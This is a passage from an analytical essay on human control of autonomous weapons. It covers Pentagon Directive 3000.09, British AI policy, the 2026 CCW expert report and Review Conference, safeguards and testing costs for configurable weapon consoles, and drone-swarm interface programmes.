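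The paragraphs on commanders are general and don't specify who may write a rule for automatic fire, who must approve it, when it expires, or whether anyone must keep a record of it. The rules for development are much stricter. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before a service fields them.

This gap matters more for a mission-configured weapon, because the senior officials, like the lawyers who review it, can approve only the range of rules that the console accepts. A department-wide directive could require each service to have its own procedures, though it is perhaps the wrong place to set out those for a single ship.

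An exemption from the senior review raises the same problem. Scharre notes that the review applies to any weapon with an autonomous mode, and gives Aegis and Patriot as examples of systems whose modes vary in autonomy. But the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed platform against urgent or overwhelming attacks, provided they select equipment rather than people as targets. Aegis and Patriot seem to fit this exemption in their usual role.

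Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside those conditions without specific approval. A watch team with an Aegis-style console might do so by accident, for example by writing a statement that makes the system fire automatically at every unidentified aircraft within 150 km, whether or not an attack is under way. That would hardly be local defence, yet nobody would have altered the weapon in the ordinary sense. A crew with a few fixed modes has fewer ways to make this mistake, although it could still leave automatic mode on when there is no threat of attack.

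### The American revisions of 2026

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. The 90 days ran out by the end of September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new directive by the start of December, so the requirements above are the latest public ones.

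It could have revised them without publishing them, as it did in April with its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the doctrine and found the passage on AI initiating actions under human monitoring in a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the chapter, the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

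The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply any. An appendix on the history of automated targeting adds that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever tool they use.

The Pentagon's public position is more conservative than the new chapter. An official promised a human "in the loop" for critical decisions and told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This does not directly contradict the chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future. But Aegis and Patriot can already select and engage targets in automatic mode, so the statement is accurate only if the official did not count their software as AI. Directive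 3000.09 avoids that ambiguity by covering autonomous weapons whether or not they use AI.

None of this creates a new rule about interfaces. A chapter on the prospect of AI initiating an action under human monitoring describes something like Patriot's automatic mode or an Aegis automatic-fire statement, and it could fit either mission-configured or fixed-mode control. If the new directive keeps the clause on time and area, such systems will still have to stay within a commander's limits. Dropping the clause would remove the strongest argument in American policy for mission settings.

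### A British policy

Britain's rules focus more on AI than on the type of weapon. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which directs how its staff and the armed forces apply five ethical principles for AI it adopted in 2022. One principle requires the relevant people to understand an AI system and its outputs, and designers to make the means of understanding an explicit part of the system. Another calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout the system's life.

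A fixed-mode weapon could satisfy both with a clear display, a mode switch and a way to abort. The first principle may be harder to meet with a mission-configured weapon, because operators have to understand how their rules combine. The policy concerns AI, so a weapon that only checks speed and bearing against written conditions might fall outside it.

### What the UN experts agreed

States negotiate about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States have made a time limit binding in the amended protocol on mines, which requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days and allows few failures. This is a fixed-mode limit because the manufacturer builds it into the mine.

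In 2023 the convention's parties asked the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be binding. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains agreed proposals and creates no new legal duties.

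Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Read literally, this description would still cover Patriot in semi-automatic mode, because it depends on what a system can do, and Patriot could still fire by itself in automatic mode.

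In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari worries that the description is so broad that it could cover assets that merely feed data to a weapon. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. In a network where any sensor may supply any launcher, it might be impossible to list a weapon's components in advance. Under this reading, a data link that supplied tracks to a ship's doctrine statements might need a legal review as part of the weapon. Such a review seems reasonable, since a failed data link contributed to the crew's confusion in the Gettysburg shootdown.

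According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. He also mentioned measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

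The group's draft of nine months earlier, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), was closer to an interface specification. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and included limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. It also covered mission parameters and deactivation. These are nearly the same settings as in the radar example. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces limits on targets, duration and scope, along with operator training, to the group's 2023 report.

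The December draft shows what states were considering but is not a reliable guide to the wording they adopted. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the cuts from the final report included references to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

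Those cuts affect interfaces directly. A console's settings are chosen during design, and traceability could have supported a duty to log who wrote a rule and when. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but does not attribute each cut to a particular state. The Pentagon's own directive requires technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, so the United States already accepts something similar to traceability as policy, though it can change that policy without other states' agreement.

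Even the fuller draft would not have settled the choice between the two designs, because either a designer at the factory or an operator before a mission can limit a weapon's targets and flight time. "Context-appropriate" favours mission settings, since a limit that suits an empty sea may not suit a busy strait. But a state could answer that its commanders adapt to the context by choosing where and when to use a fixed-mode weapon.

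### Where states disagree

Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law of war, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the September report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use.

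Türkiye's second point is easy to accept, since requiring constant direct control would rule out both Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode. Its first point would leave the report with little effect on interfaces, because if control means only what existing law requires, a state could keep its current consoles and argue that its users comply.

Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", and feared that countries would take many different approaches. Britain and China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that others could accept. Neither called for a binding treaty at that meeting.

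The ICRC's working paper for the September session (ICRC, 2026) went further than the agreed elements. It proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and allowing other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. Both rules would limit the target types an operator could choose from. Under the proposed ban, a console that offered "any person in this area" as a target would be unlawful, however carefully the operator set the time and the boundary.

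Support for a treaty grew quickly, though the published counts measure different things. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. According to the ICRC, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026 for a resolution calling for an instrument. That vote is weaker evidence of what states would sign, because supporting a resolution commits a state to less than joining a treaty.

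### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed one and that around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention's 128 parties work by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

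The parties instead gave the expert group two more years. The group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

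The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. States had discussed the subject for more than ten years without agreeing to draft anything, but Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that they have yet to agree on any specific prohibition or restriction.

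If the experts recommend a protocol in 2028 and the parties adopt it, it would bind only the states that join. The United States might well stay out. Aegis and Patriot crews would then still work under the existing law of war and whatever version of Directive 3000.09 was in force, and the Pentagon would still decide how much of a weapon's logic its operators could set.

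## Can the two designs be combined and tested?

An armed force can combine mission-configured and fixed-mode control in one weapon. Engineers could build in a few limits that nobody in the field can lift, let operators choose settings within them, and supply some tested presets as starting points. Crews could load a preset unchanged when short of time, or adapt it when they have more.

Suppose a warship with such a system spends a night near a busy air route. The settings for automatic fire at missiles might look like this (all the values are invented):

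| Setting | Designer's limit | Preset for busy airspace | Crew's choice for the night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 40 km at most | 20 km at most | 10 km at most |
| Closing speed | 200 metres per second at least | 250 at least | 250 at least |
| Altitude | 5,000 metres at most | 300 at most | 300 at most |
| Sector | 180 degrees at most | 90 degrees | 60 degrees, facing the enemy coast |
| Duration | 12 hours at most | 6 hours | 4 hours |

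The designer's altitude limit keeps airliners at cruising height safe from automatic fire, whatever the crew enters, as long as the ship measures their altitude correctly. The range limit would rule out the earlier example statement, which covered every unidentified aircraft within 150 km.

Limits like these catch only gross mistakes, because they must suit every mission the weapon will have. Most of the protection comes from the narrower preset, which has its own risks. If crews nearly always load it unchanged, they are in effect using a fixed-mode weapon, and may understand its logic no better than Patriot crews understood theirs. They could also load the wrong preset. Kahn and colleagues report that drop-down menus without clear distinctions were central to a false ballistic missile alert in Hawaii. A console that listed "Gulf 2" directly above "Gulf 3" would make the same kind of mistake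 more likely.

### Hard and soft limits

A limit can block an action or merely warn against it. Kahn and colleagues describe how the two leading airliner makers differ on this. Airbus uses hard limits, which prevent pilots from making a manoeuvre that would damage the aircraft or put it out of control. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn pilots but let them proceed if they insist.

In June 2009, ice on Air France flight 447, an Airbus over the Atlantic, made its speed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft (its wings lost lift), and it crashed. Airbus pilots rarely encounter a stall because the automation normally prevents one. Since this aircraft stalled, that protection cannot have been working. So many warnings went off at once that the crew struggled to recognise what was happening. Some people also worried that automation had eroded pilots'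 skills.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to help prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained the change to them well. The NTSB found that the pilots on these flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided crashing, did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it assessed the danger.

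Neither case cleanly compares hard limits with soft ones. The 737 MAX pilots were struggling with an automatic function, not overriding a warning, and the Air France crew lost their hard limit along with their speed readings. Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if the maker applies it consistently and explains it to users.

The accidents do suggest how each approach could fail in a weapon. A hard limit on altitude fails if the ship misreads the altitude, and a crew that has relied on the limit for years may be poor at judging tracks without it. An override works only if operators know what the automation is doing and react as fast as the designer assumed. In the earlier example of a friendly jet with a broken transponder, operators had 17 seconds after launch to react.

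Unlike Airbus's approach, a hard limit on a weapon can restrict the automation and leave people free to act. A console could block automatic fire above 5,000 metres but still let an officer launch at a higher target by hand. If an enemy missile came in above that height, the crew would need time to authorise the shot, as in semi-automatic mode.

A captain could still fire at friendly jets by mistake, as happened on the USS Gettysburg. Designers could restrict what a captain may order, but that might leave a ship defenceless against an unforeseen attack. For human decisions, they should probably go no further than a soft limit that requires a second confirmation.

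### Deveraux's checklist

Designers cannot know tomorrow's mission, so somebody in the field has to choose the settings. Deveraux proposes a checklist for the staff who plan a mission with an autonomous weapon:

- **Operational parameters:** the flight paths, the engagement areas, and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Targets:** what each type of weapon may attack in each phase of the operation. He would model this on the matrix that armies already use to coordinate artillery and other fire support.
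- **Justification:** the tactical reasons for using an autonomous weapon, written into the unit's orders. The unit might have poor communications or no air support, or be in extreme danger.

He calls these three items a starting point. For the loitering munition in the radar example, the staff might plan a route around the nearby village and keep the 1 km area and the 30-minute limit. They might also permit attacks on radars only until friendly troops brought their own radars forward. Finally, they would have to write down why they needed a weapon that finds its own target.

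Deveraux prefers this to broad restrictions on targets, such as a Pentagon rule that autonomous weapons may attack only easily recognised equipment like air defence systems and tracked vehicles. He accepts that such a rule would answer the most pressing international concerns, but thinks it would make the weapons much less useful. His preference makes sense for limits that depend on the mission, but is less convincing for limits that every mission needs, because designers can enforce those more reliably than a tired planning staff can.

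The checklist is also limited to planning. It has no items on who entered the settings, whether those settings match the plan, or which other rules are active. Deveraux treats defence against incoming missiles as a separate category, "human-machine teaming", so Aegis and Patriot in their usual role are not his main concern. A Patriot commander could still answer every item, but could enter only some of the answers into the weapon.

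### Safeguards for a configurable weapon

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, collected 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. The researchers want engineers to turn the questions into contract requirements, and commanders to use them as a checklist before operations. The list is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it is not evidence that any safeguard works. No public trial seems to have tested safeguards one at a time on a weapon console, so most of the evidence comes from accidents.

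The force has to decide who has the authority to write rules before anyone writes one. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the people accountable for a weapon are the only ones physically able to hand decisions over to it. Restricting access guards against a well-meant change by someone who does not know what else it will affect, like the officer in the earlier example whose identification rule made a ship fire at an airliner.

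Deveraux would match authority to risk. A division or joint task force might control weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion controlled less controversial ones. A ship's captain might let anyone on watch narrow a weapons rule or switch it off, but let no one else widen it. This still needs care, because if a sailor narrows the rule that labels airliners, more airliners go unlabelled, and a weapons rule aimed at unidentified tracks then covers more of them. Patriot's history shows that orders from above can change how crews use a weapon, but it doesn't show that restricting access prevents accidents.

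A second person can catch a mistyped number or an aircraft that the rule's author forgot. But the Tornado shootdown suggests that people check poorly when they only have to confirm. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who considers a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff fully automated in practice. Someone checking a colleague's rule could approve it just as readily. The check would probably work better if the checker first wrote down which of several sample tracks the ship should fire at, then compared those answers with what the console would do.

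Two careful people can still miss how rules interact, so the crew should simulate the whole set before activating it. They could replay the previous day's air traffic and list every track that the ship would have fired at. This replay would probably miss the Tornado's problem, because most aircraft in the recording would have working transponders. The crew could then delete every friendly reply and run the recording again. If the rules judge each track separately, this one run shows how the ship would respond to the loss of any single aircraft's transponder.

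Good test results do not guarantee safe operation. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising fleets of robots, reports that no universal metric reliably predicts whether an autonomous plan will remain sound once it is running, and therefore describes human experts as essential for checking plans. Someone also has to act on bad results, which the Army failed to do after its Patriot tests before 2003.

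During the watch, a display of the active rules helps prevent mode errors, such as the order to ready the launchers that led to the loss of the Navy F-18. The evidence for this safeguard is better than for the others, since reviews of the Patriot losses, the McCain collision and the Hawaii alert all found fault with displays or controls. But the evidence that bad displays cause errors is stronger than the evidence that good ones prevent them. Air France 447 is a warning against adding an alarm for everything. Instead of listing six statements, a console could highlight the few tracks that will trigger automatic fire within a minute if they stay on course.

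Rules can also go out of date even when everyone can see them. With an expiry time, someone must renew a rule or it lapses. Deveraux discusses the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small American weapon that could search for its own targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or duration grew. Their concern was reasonable, though it was a judgement rather than a measurement. Because a rule could expire in the middle of an attack, the console would have to warn the watch well beforehand and keep the rule in force until any engagement under way had ended.

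The default determines what happens when a rule lapses or a radio link fails. Deveraux interprets Directive 3000.09 as requiring a weapon to return to base or destroy itself if it can neither finish its mission within its limits nor get new guidance. This suits a loitering munition, although he points out that it burdens units with poor communications. A warship must keep defending itself, so semi-automatic fire would be a sensible default.

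When the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, it left control to pilots who did not understand the state of the aircraft. A console that drops to semi-automatic mode should show the crew why it did so and which tracks now need a decision. The best evidence that defaults matter comes from the Patriot system, whose automatic default Kahn and colleagues count among the reasons operators trusted it too much.

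After the mission, a log addresses the failure to learn from mistakes. Stumborg and colleagues want it to record inputs, actions, interactions and outcomes, to establish who was accountable and to improve tactics and technology. Without such records, the 737 MAX investigators could not have compared what the pilots did with what Boeing had assumed. But a log cannot prevent the first accident, and the second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first, before anyone had fixed the problem.

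### The cost of testing 40,000 configurations

Simulating the rules chosen for one mission is far easier than testing every set of rules a crew might choose. If a console has six rules that can be on or off, and four limits with five possible values each, the rules give 2⁶ = 64 combinations and the limits give 5⁴ = 625. The crew can then choose among 64 × 625 = 40,000 configurations, whereas a fixed-mode weapon might have three.

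Running all 40,000 configurations through 100 simulated one-minute situations each would take one computer about seven and a half years in real time, compared with five hours for the three fixed modes. A hundred computers could finish all the configurations in about four weeks, so simulation is practical. Tests with people would take too long, because a single crew spending one hour on each configuration would need about 20 years of full-time work. A major software update could then make much of that work obsolete.

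Designers can reduce the number of configurations by restricting the settings. If they keep two of the six rules permanently on and allow only three values for each limit, 2⁴ × 3⁴ = 1,296 configurations remain, about 3 per cent of the original number. Testers can then devote most of their trials with real crews to the presets, which crews are likely to use most. However, a crew might need a value that the designers removed.

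For limits that can only add targets when loosened, testers also don't need to try every setting. They can run the loosest permitted settings against friendly and civil aircraft, because an aircraft that does not draw fire under those settings will not draw it under tighter ones. They can run the tightest settings against missiles, because a missile engaged under those settings will also be engaged under looser ones. This does not work for identification rules, because tightening one can expose more aircraft to fire.

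Testers could instead take a random sample. If they try 300 of the 40,000 configurations and find no dangerous ones, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent are dangerous. That could still leave almost 400 dangerous configurations. Crews also do not choose at random, so they could favour the kind of configuration that the sample missed.

A more systematic method is to include every pair of settings at least once, such as a particular rule switched on with a 10 km range. Twenty-five well-chosen configurations are enough, and fewer would not be, because two limits with five values each already have 25 pairs. These tests could reveal that an identification rule and a weapons rule are dangerous together, if the simulated traffic included an aircraft that triggered both. They could miss a fault that appeared only when both rules were on and the range was 40 km.

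None of these methods covers situations the testers did not imagine, and this limit applies equally to the three fixed modes. There may also be more than three combinations to test, because a choice between ready and standby launchers, like the one on Patriot, would turn three modes into six combinations.

### Drone and swarm controls in 2026

The Pentagon is developing an interface that would let operators give rules to a group of drones in ordinary language. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit launched a competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (DIU, 2026). The software would turn a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for uncrewed vehicles. The head of the warfare group wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities instead of "clicking through menus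 or programming behaviors".

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) gives an example from the guidance for companies, in which the vehicles should hold their position, save battery and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This conditional rule resembles a doctrine statement. NextGen Defense, a trade outlet, also reports that the swarm must stay within the operator's constraints. As described, the Orchestrator is therefore close to the mission-configured end of the scale.

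But the order does not define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do once one crosses the line. If the software fills these gaps, its designers have written part of the rule, and the operator may not know which part. An Aegis statement with a speed threshold takes more work to write but leaves less to interpretation. The Orchestrator could reduce this problem by displaying each order as exact conditions and asking the operator to confirm them.

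The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reports that at least two of the selected bids included OpenAI's technology. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the technology would only translate commands into digital instructions, and would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or authorising targets. Translation errors could still affect what the swarm does. If the language model dropped "north of the river" from an order, the drones could search the wrong side.

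The guidance that Breaking Defense quotes addresses one of the display problems. Jamming or terrain may cut the link to the vehicles, so the system must realistically show operators whether they can communicate and what the vehicles are doing, "preventing false assumptions of control".

No public results yet show whether any entry achieves this. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a Pentagon statement of 19 November, in which an official said the programme was building capabilities that reduce operators' workload. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested entries live and considered workload and the ability to integrate different vehicles. The Pentagon plans to publish the results after the competition. Low workload would be welcome, but it would not show that the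 vehicles did what the operator intended.

A Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge, held on 8 January, is harder to classify. One drone led three others, which struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Under the Pentagon's definition, the swarm was semi-autonomous if the operator chose those particular tanks and autonomous if the leader drone chose them. Neither the narrator nor Auterion explained which limits the operator could set.

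*Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), by the British arms company BAE Systems, describes something closer to a combined design. An operator gives a team of drones a goal and an area, and the software plans the mission. A separate layer checks every proposed action against the rules of engagement, human authorisation and geographic boundaries before the drones carry it out. This layer is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same inputs. In the company's imagined mission, the drones find a target, plan the strike and then wait for a human decision.

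BAE Systems supplies no test data and does not explain who can edit the constraints. Boundaries that operators can redraw are mission settings, while those that only engineers can change are hard limits. The checks would also depend on correct identification. If the software labelled a friendly jet as a missile, a check on target type would pass it every time, and the person authorising the strike would have to notice the mistake.
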